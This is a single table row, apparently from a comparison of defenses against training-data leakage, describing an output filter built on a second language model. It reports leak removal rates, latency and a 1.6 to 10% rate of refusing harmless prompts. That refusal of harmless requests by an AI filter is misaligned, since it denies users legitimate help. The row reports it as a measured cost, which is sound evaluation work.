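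| Output filter (CTIGuardian with GPT-4o mini) | A second language model for every query | None | Removed 92 to 94% of leaks from replies, none from the weights | About 2.3 seconds per query; refused 1.6 to 10% of harmless prompts |
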